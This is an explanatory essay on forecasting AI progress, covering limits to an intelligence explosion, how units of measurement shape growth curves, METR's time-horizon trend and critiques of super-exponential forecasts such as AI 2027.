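| Intelligence itself | Even a perfect reasoner has to run experiments, and can't predict chaotic systems far ahead |
| Physical resources | The solar system has only one star, and spreading beyond it would be slow |
| The type of hardware | The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows |
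| The type of algorithm | The best possible neural network may not make the best use of computing power |
| Training data | A lot of human knowledge has never been written down |
| The starting system | The first AI to improve itself may have weaknesses that stall it early |

Kurzweil's reply about new technologies applies to the last four limits, since someone could invent different hardware or find new sources of data. It doesn't apply to the first two, but those may be too high to matter much to a forecast for this century. Growth could also stop because a system becomes too large and complicated to improve, long before it is close to perfect. Ord concludes that different intelligence explosions might end at different levels.

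### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI will come close to the higher ceilings. He argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, which he thinks needs much stronger evidence than its defenders have given.

One of Thorstad's reasons is that good ideas get harder to find, which β measures in Jones's equation. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became 18 times less productive, and Moore's law continued only because companies put far more people and money into that research. Thorstad adds that AI systems doing research would face the same problem, because the shortage of easy ideas comes from the subject rather than the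 people studying it.

This shows that returns diminish, but in Jones's model growth can still speed up if better AI adds research labour fast enough. Thorstad's own chip example suggests it might. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research productivity fell 18-fold, so each doubling took roughly 14% more research effort than the last. If AI systems running on these chips did the research, each doubling of computing power could supply up to 100% more effort.

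That calculation assumes that research needs only computing power, which Thorstad denies in his argument about bottlenecks. Whatever AI can't speed up would hold back research, as it would the wider economy. Better hardware requires mines, factories and power stations, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

He is probably right about overnight, but this kind of bottleneck limits the speed of improvement, not the level that AI can eventually reach.

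Infobae reports that METR, in its study of Anthropic, found no evidence of major bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. METR changed its mind several times during the study and had little confidence in this conclusion. Anthropic removed from the published report most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't check it.

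Thorstad would call this local evidence. He makes the same complaint about the philosopher David Chalmers, who argued that small differences in the ability to design machines can have huge effects. Chalmers's example was Alan Turing, who helped to invent the computer when an average person of his time designed nothing comparable. Turing worked when the field was new and the easy ideas were still available, so his case can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. A year without bottlenecks can't show it either, though it counts against anyone who expected AI to level off within that year. Thorstad asks for strong evidence from people who expect growth to continue through many orders of magnitude, and Alexander asks for a reason from people who are sure it will stop before AI becomes dangerous. Both demands are fair, because each forecast requires knowing roughly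 where the ceiling is.

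## Does the shape of a curve depend on the unit of measurement?

The choice of vertical scale can make a curve look straight, exponential or infinite. A chess program's yearly gains form a straight line in one common unit and an exponential in another. This matters most for abilities such as intelligence, which have no natural unit. Counts of inventions have a related problem, because dividing them by population can turn a rising curve into a falling one.

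### Which numbers can double?

In 1946 the American psychologist S. S. Stevens classified measurement scales by how much information their numbers carry. An ordinal scale gives only an order. On the Mohs scale of hardness, fluorite (4) ranks above gypsum (2) because fluorite scratches gypsum. Fluorite isn't twice as hard in any useful sense, and geologists could renumber the minerals 2 and 50 without losing any information.

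On an interval scale, equal differences in the number represent equal differences in the quantity, but zero is arbitrary. When a room warms from 10°C to 20°C, the Celsius reading doubles, but the Fahrenheit reading goes from 50 to 68. If the room then warms to 40°C, the second rise is twice the first on both scales. A ratio scale, such as those used for length, money and population, also has a true zero. A village that grows from 120 people to 240 has doubled whether the census counts people singly or in dozens.

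Doubling times and percentage growth are meaningful only on a ratio scale. On an interval scale we can say a quantity rose twice as much this year as last, and on an ordinal scale only that it rose. METR's time horizons are on a ratio scale, since two hours is twice as long as one. When a horizon doubles, the tasks are twice as long, but that doesn't mean the AI system is twice as capable.

Ord argues that researchers disagree about which abilities to count as intelligence and how to weight them. Some, such as the AI researcher François Chollet, would divide capability by the data and computing power needed to achieve it. Ord adds that even if everyone agreed on how to rank all AI systems, the ranking would be only an ordinal scale, and someone would still have to decide which numbers to attach to it.

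### Relabelling the axis

Suppose a company releases a new version of a program every year, and each version beats all the earlier ones. Here are four ways to score the versions that all rank them correctly.

| Year | Straight | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Levelling off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 1.88 |
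| 4 | 5 | 16 | 3 | 1.94 |
| 5 | 6 | 32 | 6 | 1.97 |
| 6 | 7 | 64 | infinite | 1.98 |

We can change the shape of any series that never stops rising by changing its unit of measurement. The series passes each level only once, so we can replace each level with the time *t*, in years, when the series reached it, which gives a straight line. Replacing *t* with 2^t makes the series exponential, and replacing it with 6/(6 − *t*) makes it a hyperbola that reaches infinity in year 6. The version released that year is still an ordinary program, and the company may well release a better one in year 7, but the hyperbolic scale has no higher number for it.

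If the version from year 4 is the first to beat its designer, that happens in year 4 on all four scales. So a forecast that names a task and a date means the same on any scale.

The forecasting method may still depend on the scale. Suppose two analysts in year 4 each draw a straight line through the last two scores. The one using the first column expects a score of 6 in year 5, while the one using the second expects 24 in year 5 and 32 in year 6. But 6 and 32 are scores for the same version, so the analysts disagree by a year about when it will arrive. To justify either line, they would need a reason to think that progress raises the score on that scale by the same amount each year.

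### An infinity on the way to 100%

Suppose a machine carries out one step after another. It fails on 10% of steps at first, and engineers cut that rate by two percentage points a year.

| Year | Failure rate | Reliability | Mean steps between failures | Chance of completing 50 steps without failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10% | 90% | 10 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 8% | 92% | 12.5 | 1.5% |
| 2 | 6% | 94% | 16.7 | 4.5% |
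| 3 | 4% | 96% | 25 | 13% |
| 4 | 2% | 98% | 50 | 36% |
| 5 | 0% | 100% | infinite | 100% |

Reliability rises in a straight line, but the mean number of steps between failures is one divided by the failure rate, or 50 / (5 − *t*). This is a hyperbola with a vertical asymptote in year 5. It has the same form as Korotayev's equation for milestones, though here the asymptote means only that the machine stops making mistakes then.

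Ord uses an example of this kind to introduce a distinction from physics. When Karl Schwarzschild described a black hole mathematically in 1916, his equations had an infinity at the event horizon. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from his choice of coordinates. They call it a coordinate singularity. The infinity at the centre of the black hole is an essential singularity, because no change of coordinates removes it. In the table, the infinity in year 5 is a coordinate singularity, because it disappears when we measure reliability instead.

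The distinction is harder to apply outside physics. We can remove any infinity by relabelling, for example by plotting 1 − 1/*A* instead of *A*, so relabelling alone can't show which infinities are essential. Physicists can tell them apart using measures of curvature that are the same in all coordinates, which stay finite at a black hole's horizon and become infinite at its centre. AI researchers have not agreed on an equivalent measure.

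The number of steps between failures can still be a useful measure. Someone who needs 50 successful steps in a row gains much more from the improvement between years 4 and 5 than from the one between years 0 and 1, though each adds two points of reliability. The last column shows this difference without going to infinity.

No test could confirm that the mean is infinite either. If the machine completes 300 steps without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a machine with that rate has a 5% chance of passing. The mean could therefore be as low as 100 steps.

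### What would an infinite time horizon mean?

A time horizon behaves somewhat like the mean number of steps between failures. If the machine in the table fails at random, its 50% horizon, the number of steps it has an even chance of completing, is about 6.6 in year 0, about 34 in year 4 and also infinite in year 5. Real agents are less simple than this machine. GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of a given length and always failed at others, so random mistakes at a constant rate can't explain all its failures.

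Ord concludes that an AI system with an infinite horizon would complete the kinds of tasks in METR's benchmark with perfect reliability, however long they were. It might still be bad at learning on the job, need far more examples than a person, or lack creativity. Another system could also be better at the same kinds of work if it solved harder problems with less computing power.

He adds that the horizon measures duration rather than speed, so a rise to infinity wouldn't by itself shorten the generation time. His point would hold even if METR could time people on tasks of any length.

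### Chess ratings

Chess players have two standard ways to describe the same gains. In the model behind Elo ratings, each player has a strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. The Elo rating is a logarithm of strength, scaled so that a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a program starts level with an opponent who never improves, and gains 200 points a year. Ignoring draws, its results are as follows.

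| Year | Elo lead | Odds of winning | Share of games won |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 200 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 | 600 | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| 4 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |

The program improves linearly in Elo and exponentially in odds, while its share of wins levels off. Ord complains that researchers have contrasted linear progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, when the contrast may come only from the use of Elo. He doesn't think it is clear which description is better.

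Elo is an interval scale. If the organisers added 1,000 points to every rating, the predicted results would stay the same, so a player's rise from 1,000 to 2,000 isn't a meaningful doubling. Strength is a ratio scale, and doubling it doubles a player's odds against the same opponent. That still doesn't make the player twice as good at chess, because "twice as good" would first have to be defined.

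### Which infinities survive a change of scale?

The date at which a curve reaches infinity depends less on the unit of measurement than its shape does. Ord calls two measures "similar" if neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar. For example, the hyperbola 10/(10 − *t*) reaches 10 in year 9, 100 in year 9.9 and 1,000 in year 9.99. Its logarithm to base 10 is only 1, 2 and 3 at those times, but it also grows without limit, so both curves reach infinity in year 10.

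The same progress can be super-exponential, exponential or linear depending on the measure. The series 4, 16, 256, 65,536 grows super-exponentially. Its logarithms to base 2 are 2, 4, 8 and 16, which is exponential growth, and taking logarithms again gives 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear.

The exponent *r* in the power-law equation changes as well. If *A* follows dA/dt = kA^r and *B* is the square of *A*, then

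dB/dt = 2A × dA/dt = 2kA^(r + 1) = 2kB^((r + 1)/2)

If *B* is the square of *A*, an exponent of 1.3 for *A* becomes 1.15 for *B*. Squaring halves the gap between the exponent and 1, so it can't move an exponent from one side of 1 to the other. It also doubles the percentage growth rate, so the formula 1 / ((*r* − 1) × initial growth rate) gives the same singularity date for both.

Reliability and the number of steps between failures aren't similar, because reliability can't pass 100% while the number of steps can grow without limit. A narrow measure and a broad one may not be similar either. Ord's example is computing efficiency. An AI system with unlimited computing power could solve many problems, but perhaps not those whose answers no one has a clear way to score, since much recent progress has relied on training with answers a program can check. Efficiency could then go to infinity while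 the system remained worse than people at some kinds of thinking.

With this result, anyone comparing equations can ask whether there is an end date without first choosing between a measure and its logarithm. The result is less helpful with data, which stop well short of infinity.

### Counting ideas

Doubling has a definite meaning on a ratio scale, but someone still has to choose which quantity to plot. In the next example, the number of researchers doubles each decade, while the total stock of ideas starts at 800 and grows by half each decade.

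| Decade | Researchers | New ideas | Growth in stock | New ideas per researcher | Growth per 100 researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 | 400 | 50% | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 600 | 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 3 | 400 | 900 | 50% | 2.25 | 12.5% |
| 4 | 800 | 1,350 | 50% | 1.7 | 6.25% |

Output is rising, its growth rate is constant and each researcher is producing less. A headline about innovation could truthfully report any of these.

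*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) uses the measure in the last column. It defines research productivity as the long-run growth rate divided by the number of researchers. By this measure, productivity has fallen sharply in the industries, products and firms it covers. For computer chips, it has fallen 18-fold, as Thorstad mentions, because each doubling now takes 18 times as many researchers.

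Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why percentage growth should be the benchmark. After 21 doublings, the number of components on a chip and the number added each year are both about two million times what they were at the start. The number of researchers has grown 18-fold, so research productivity has fallen 18-fold when measured by percentage growth but risen more than 100,000-fold when measured by components added.

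Bloom's measure is the right one for asking whether a fixed number of people could keep exponential growth going. They could not, and this matters for every curve that someone extends at a constant percentage rate. But the measure doesn't show whether researchers are now achieving less of value, because that depends on how much another component is worth on a chip that already has billions.

For the whole economy, even the percentage trend is in dispute. Economists measure productivity as the output that extra labour and capital don't explain. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon (2022) found that it rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2% in the first year but by only 1% once it has reached 200, though nothing about the yearly gain has changed. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*,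 reached the same conclusion for the United States, even when their statistical method began by treating steady additions as unlikely. (This is Callum Jones, not the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom.)

A commenter in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth being linear* cites a reanalysis in which exponentials fit the longer record better. According to that reanalysis, a straight line fits recent data mainly because of assumptions about random errors. Both sides may be partly right. In Philippon's own model, the size of the yearly gain has to change in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930, and a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, can look exponential over a long period.

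A newer reply, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* by Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), splits research productivity into two steps, from research spending to patents and from patents to firm growth. They followed the patents of all US firms over 45 years. Patents per unit of research spending rose on average, but firms grew less than before for a given growth in patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell.

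This is good evidence that the problem may lie outside the laboratory. However, a patent is a legal unit, and a firm can take out three patents on an invention that would once have been covered by one. If firms now do this more often, patents per dollar would rise even if ideas had become scarcer.

### Innovations per head

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, Jonathan Huebner (2005), a physicist at a US Navy research centre, took 7,198 events since the Dark Ages from a published history of science and technology. He divided the number per year by world population instead of by the number of researchers, and the curve he fitted peaks in 1873. He treated the whole area under his curve for total innovations as the limit of what is economically worth developing, and calculated that the world had reached 85% of it by 2004.

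The total number of innovations behaves differently. The next table gives the values from his equation, using rounded population figures.

| Year | Innovations per billion people | World population | Total innovations per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1873 | 16 | 1.3 billion | 21 |
| 1950 | 13 | 2.6 billion | 34 |
| 1980 | 9 | 4.4 billion | 41 |
| 2000 | 6 | 6.1 billion | 36 |
| 2024 | 2.9 | 7.9 billion | 23 |

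The total keeps rising for about a century after the rate per head peaks. Huebner's equation puts the rate per head in 2024 below the highest rate of the Dark Ages, yet the total that year is slightly higher than in 1873, at the height of his golden age. He told Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, that he wasn't predicting a return of the Dark Ages. Since billions of people can use the same invention, the total is a better guide to how fast their technology changes. The rate per head comes closer to measuring how hard it is for an average person to invent something, which is what Huebner wanted to know.

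But it measures that badly if the average person changes. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, argued that the share of people in a position to innovate had been falling. Huebner had partly answered this with the number of patents granted to US residents per head of the US population, a rate that peaked in 1916. That rate doesn't follow his bell curve very well, though. Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, points out that it had halved by 1985 but was back at 75% of its peak by 1999.

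Kurzweil told Adler that the list of events was arbitrary. This is a reasonable objection, but Kurzweil had defended his own countdown chart with similar lists. If a historian picked the same number of events for every year of the twentieth century, the number of events per person would fall by almost three quarters over the century, because world population grew 3.8-fold. The same list could appear to show acceleration if it were sorted the way Modis sorted his milestones.

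John Smart, who studies accelerating change, thought the list missed innovation inside machines, such as the computing used to design a car. Huebner replied that if historians of technology don't notice something, it is probably minor. That makes historians' attention the standard of importance, the weakness Kurzweil had complained about. The nanotechnology pioneer Eric Drexler suggested instead tracking capabilities such as transport speed and the cost of computing, which have units that don't depend on a historian's choices. He noted that only some of these capabilities have grown exponentially.

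### Cheaper computing and what users get from it

The cost of computing has a clear unit, calculations per dollar, but users don't buy calculations for their own sake. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the economist John Q (2005) asked what happens to the economy if computing keeps getting cheaper. The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Suppose the price halves every two years for twenty years, or ten times in all.

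| Elasticity | Use of computing | Spending on computing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | one thirty-second |
| 1 | 1,024 times as much | unchanged |
| 1.5 | 32,768 times as much | 32 times as much |

If the elasticity is below 1, computing becomes almost free and shrinks as a share of the economy, so the economy grows at the pace of everything else. If it is above 1, computing makes up a growing share of the economy, and growth speeds up. In 2005 John Q thought the elasticity was slightly above 1.

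Spending doesn't measure benefit either, since people can value something free. But if they only do the same things more cheaply, the benefit of falling prices is limited. A household that spends $500 a year on computing saves $250 when the price first halves, then another $125, then $62.50. Calculations per dollar double each time, but the household can never save more than $500 a year. To gain more, it needs new uses or better results. One commenter on the post gave the example of digital photography, which made pictures more useful as well as cheaper.

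Other parts of a job can also hold back the gains. Another commenter, whose company had sold image software to printers for 13 years, said the speed of their work doubled about once a decade, because memory and disks had improved more slowly than processors. This is one company's experience, but it shows that customers' waiting times can improve much more slowly than chip speeds.

Some problems also need exponentially more computing for each equal improvement, and John Q mentions weather forecasting as an example. If each extra day of reliable forecast takes ten times as much computing, and calculations per dollar double every two years, forecasters with a fixed budget gain one day about every six and a half years. A graph of reliable forecast days would then be a straight line, even though calculations per dollar grow exponentially.

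## Is AI capability growing faster than exponentially?

AI capability has grown faster since 2024 than it did before, both in METR's time horizons and in the other main index of progress. Growth is super-exponential only if its doubling time keeps getting shorter. A single drop, such as from seven months to four, is a change from one exponential to a steeper one. The public data are too noisy to show whether the doubling time is still falling. The best evidence that it is comes from inside one company, which has kept most of that evidence secret.

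### From task lengths to a time horizon

The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used 170 tasks. One of the easiest, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. One of the hardest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes eight hours. METR measured each task's length as the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and a program scored the results.

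For each agent, METR fits the equation

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the agent's time horizon and β (beta) sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. If *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the paper, had a horizon of 59 minutes, and its curve reached 80% success at 15 minutes. Those two numbers fix the rest of the curve.

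| Task length | 1 minute | 15 minutes | 59 minutes | 2 hours | 4 hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicted success | 98% | 80% | 50% | 33% | 19% |

The actual results were less smooth. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the model succeeded at about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none of those lasting two to four hours. Only 14 tasks lasted between one and four hours, so replacing a few of them could have changed the horizon a lot.

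The trend is more reliable than any single horizon, because an error that affects all models equally moves the line up or down without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. Horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. Whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its fastest people remains untested. If it did, it recorded those tasks as shorter than they are for most people, which would make recent growth look too slow.

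### The doubling time since 2019

METR has since added 73 tasks, removed 15 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). The next table shows how the doubling time depends on the tasks and on the first year in the fit, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Models released | Original 170 tasks | Enlarged set of 228 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 197 days, using old estimates for the earliest models |
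| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Growth sped up even on the original tasks, so the new tasks can't explain all of the acceleration. They do make growth look faster, mainly because they lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the two sets of tasks measure slightly different kinds of difficulty.

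The same proportional increase in human time may also be harder for an AI system at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so a model can go from 3 minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Leading models crossed the easier range in 2023 and 2024, which must have made their progress look faster in those years. It can't explain the growth in 2025, which all came above that range. Between February and November, the best horizon on the enlarged task set rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling about every 113 days.

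In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks. This doubling time is roughly half the seven months in the first paper, but no shorter than the January estimate for models since 2024. The November and January estimates come from different tasks, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that the doubling time of public models is still falling.

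### What is getting harder to measure

To measure a horizon of 30 hours, METR needs many tasks of about that length, and someone has to spend 30 hours on each. It had human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January set and estimated the rest. The estimated horizon for Claude Opus 4.5, then the best model in the set, ranged from 170 to 729 minutes. Errors in task lengths also tend to inflate the 50% horizons of the strongest models. METR guessed that correcting for this could lower them by about 30%, but couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

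Tasks that need judgement, whether short or long, are hard to measure because no program can score them. METR added some of these tasks in November. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that when models designed new tests of AI, METR's researchers found none of the tests useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies train models largely on problems with checkable answers, so progress may be slower on other work.

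Some older evidence suggests that AI capability isn't growing faster than exponentially. Kwa and colleagues counted the "messy" features of each task, such as unclear feedback or a limited resource, and found that each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Success rates rose about as fast on the messier tasks as on the cleaner ones. But even the messiest tasks had only eight of the 16 features they counted, and writing a good research paper would have at least nine.

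### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch's rule of thumb is that a five-point gain corresponds to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. A horizon that doubles every seven months gains about 9 points a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months gains about 17. Exponential growth at either rate is a straight line on a graph of the index over time, while super-exponential growth would be a line that keeps bending upwards.

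Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability clearly accelerated in 2024, apparently when companies began releasing reasoning models. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller where answers are hard to check.

Whether the trend has steepened again depends on which models are included. In May 2026, *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, published in Marcus's newsletter, argued that Claude Mythos was close to the existing trend on Epoch's index, even though its time horizon had alarmed people. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* accepts that public models alone could suggest a jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. When it includes Anthropic's unreleased models, it estimates that progress since October 2025 has been about 1.9 times as fast as before.

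That figure is based on METR's study of Anthropic, which used the company's internal version of the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the evidence Anthropic removed had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

Two speed-ups in three years suggest super-exponential growth more strongly than one would. The first seems to have come from a new way of training models, which can only be introduced once. But METR attributes most of the second to AI's help with research, and that kind of help could keep shortening the doubling time.

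### Hyperbola or exponential?

In 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong reported that a hyperbola matched the time horizons much better than an exponential did. If so, an equation fitted to AI progress would have an end date in the near future. The curve was

h = A / (T − t)^q

where *T* is the end date and *q* sets how abruptly the curve rises. With *q* at 2, this is the power-law equation with an exponent *r* of 1.5. Its total squared error was 0.21, compared with 1.29 for the exponential.

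Another contributor read the code and found that the comparison was unfair. The first contributor had fitted the hyperbola to the raw horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, then judged both by their errors on the raw horizons. The same mismatch had made the Wharton paper's levelling curve look so much better than METR's line, because the largest horizons dominate a fit to raw values.

Three invented data points can reproduce the mistake. Suppose the best horizon is 3 minutes in year 0, 8 minutes in year 1 and 32 minutes in year 2. The table shows the best-fitting exponential and hyperbola (with *q* = 1) under each fitting method.

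| Curve | Fitted to | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Squared error in minutes | Squared error in logarithms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential | minutes | 2.2 | 8.4 | 32.0 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| Exponential | logarithms | 2.8 | 9.2 | 29.9 | 5.8 | 0.03 |
| Hyperbola | minutes | 4.1 | 7.3 | 32.0 | 1.7 | 0.11 |
| Hyperbola | logarithms | 3.6 | 6.5 | 32.6 | 2.9 | 0.08 |

The first contributor compared the third row with the second, which makes the hyperbola look more than three times better (an error of 1.7 against 5.8). About three quarters of the exponential's error in that comparison comes from missing the last point by two minutes. When both curves are fitted to minutes, the exponential fits better, with an error of 0.8 against the hyperbola's 1.7. It also fits better when both are fitted and judged on logarithms, with an error of 0.03 against 0.08.

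METR's data gave the same result. Fitting the exponential to the raw horizons cut its error from 1.29 to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. The exponential also had a lower error when both fits used logarithms. The first contributor agreed and corrected the post.

Kwa and colleagues had already fitted a hyperbola to the models up to early 2025, but the fit was poor, while an exponential explained at least 96% of the variation. This result counts against that particular hyperbola, but not against super-exponential growth in general. In the forum exchange, a doubly exponential curve was almost indistinguishable from the exponential over the years with data, though it predicted much faster growth afterwards.

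### A date from one series in five

Cam Pedersen made fun of such forecasts in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026), which gives a date in 2034 to the millisecond, with a countdown. The joke also shows how the choice of data can produce a date.

Pedersen tried to fit hyperbolas with one shared end date to five series: scores on an exam for language models, the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code that an AI assistant writes, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. The attempt failed because the best shared date was always the latest one the search allowed. A hyperbola with a very distant end date is nearly a straight line over the years with data, and straight lines fitted most of the series well.

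Pedersen then used a series to set the date only if some finite date fitted it better than the dates around it. Only the count of papers about emergence qualified, so the "singularity" is the date at which the curve fitted to that count becomes infinite. Removing any other series doesn't change the date, but removing this one leaves no date at all. The series on AI-written code had only two points, so it fitted every end date perfectly. When a reader found three wrong exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and the date stayed the same to the millisecond.

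Counting only the series with a finite date almost guarantees a date if someone collects enough series. Suppose noise gives a series with no real end date a one in five chance of appearing to have one. The chance that at least one series produces a date is then 67% with five independent series and 99% with twenty. A more serious forecaster can do the same thing by accident, by trying several measures and publishing the one that curves.

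### Each doubling faster than the last

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, relied partly on METR's data. In one version of its forecasting model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05. All the doublings together take ten times as long as the first, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

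A physicist who blogs as titotal criticised this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), arguing mainly that the forecasters had assumed the shape of the curve on thin evidence and that the shape largely determined the result. To show why the shape matters, the next table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one month of work (167 hours) from two starting points.

| Starting horizon | Doubling time stays at 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
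| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 42 months | 28 months |
| 15 seconds | 69 months | 36 months |

Starting with AI systems that are sixty times worse delays the result by more than two years in the first case but by only eight months in the second. From either starting point, the super-exponential curve reaches infinity after 45 months. The super-exponential forecast therefore depends mostly on the 10% figure and very little on how good today's AI is.

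Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, accepted some corrections but defended the general shape of the curve. He argued that if AI ever manages every task that people can do, however long, its horizon has to become infinite on some date, which can't happen under exponential growth. Kwa and colleagues make the same point in their paper. Lifland also thought that doubling a task's length requires fewer new skills when the task is already long, so going from one year to two is easier than from one day to two.

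The first argument is right, but it implies only that the curve must steepen at some point before AI can do everything people can. It doesn't show that the curve was already steepening in 2025 or that each doubling would take 10% less time than the last. The second argument is plausible, but nobody has tested it, because METR has few tasks longer than a day.

In December 2025 the group replaced the model. The new one put full automation of coding about three years later than the old one had, mostly because the forecasters expected AI to help less before that point.

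Measured horizons have fallen behind the scenario's curve. In August 2025, tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and a commenter noted that the *AI 2027* curve reached four hours by the end of that year. An early version of Claude Mythos reached only about three hours the following spring. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is also slightly longer than the assumption implies. A doubling time that started at four months in early 2025 and shrank by 10% with each doubling would have averaged 2.9 months up to November 2026 and ended below two. But the gap between 2.9 and 3.6 is about the size of METR's usual margin of error, so the data don't refute the assumption.

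On another measure, events are ahead of *AI 2027*. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* calculates that the speed-up METR found at Anthropic came several months earlier than in the scenario. After METR's study, Kokotajlo wrote that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). *Quickly, There's No Time* agrees that forecasts should have shortened but puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 somewhat below one half. It also asks whether people should be so sensitive to exactly where a few points fall on one graph.

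### Benchmarks and real research

Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, thinks these forecasts rest on the wrong data. In a September 2026 essay, he compared benchmark results with OpenAI's records of its own research. Epoch's rule of thumb implied that two of OpenAI's recent models should succeed 80% of the time on tasks lasting about 4 and 11 hours, respectively. In OpenAI's records for July, the task length for 80% success was about 15 minutes. Even on shorter tasks, the models succeeded without help only 86% of the time.

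In November, Naam added data from Google. For the same models, the horizons implied by the index were 33 times longer than those inside OpenAI and 41 times longer than those inside Google. The curve in *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high for both companies.

OpenAI's own report, *Research acceleration*, gives a more mixed picture. It says that humans are still central to OpenAI's research, and that agents succeed alone at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs but at only 25% of jobs writing code to run and serve its models. It also shows fast improvement on long tasks. The first two rows of the next table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting a curve like METR's to the first two, with the midpoint of each range (on a log scale) as the task length.

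| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon is close to Naam's figure and barely grew, but the 50% horizon more than doubled in seven months, or about once every five months. Naam's conclusion that AI is improving slowly at real work therefore depends heavily on using the 80% horizon. The estimate is rough, since two points determine the whole curve and researchers may have given agents different work in October than in March.

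The 80% horizon may be stuck because an agent can't finish some tasks alone, an objection Naam lists among the replies to his essay. Suppose 15% of tasks at every length need a person, for example to give permission. The agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but at only 59% of them to reach 50%. A few impossible tasks can therefore hold down the 80% horizon for a long time while the agent gets much better at everything else.

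Part of the gap may also come from differences in who is being timed. METR times people who are new to a project. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a handful of real jobs, these newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI's estimates of task length are for its own researchers, the same job could count as two hours for METR and 7 to 24 minutes for OpenAI. That would shrink a 33-fold gap to between two- and sevenfold.

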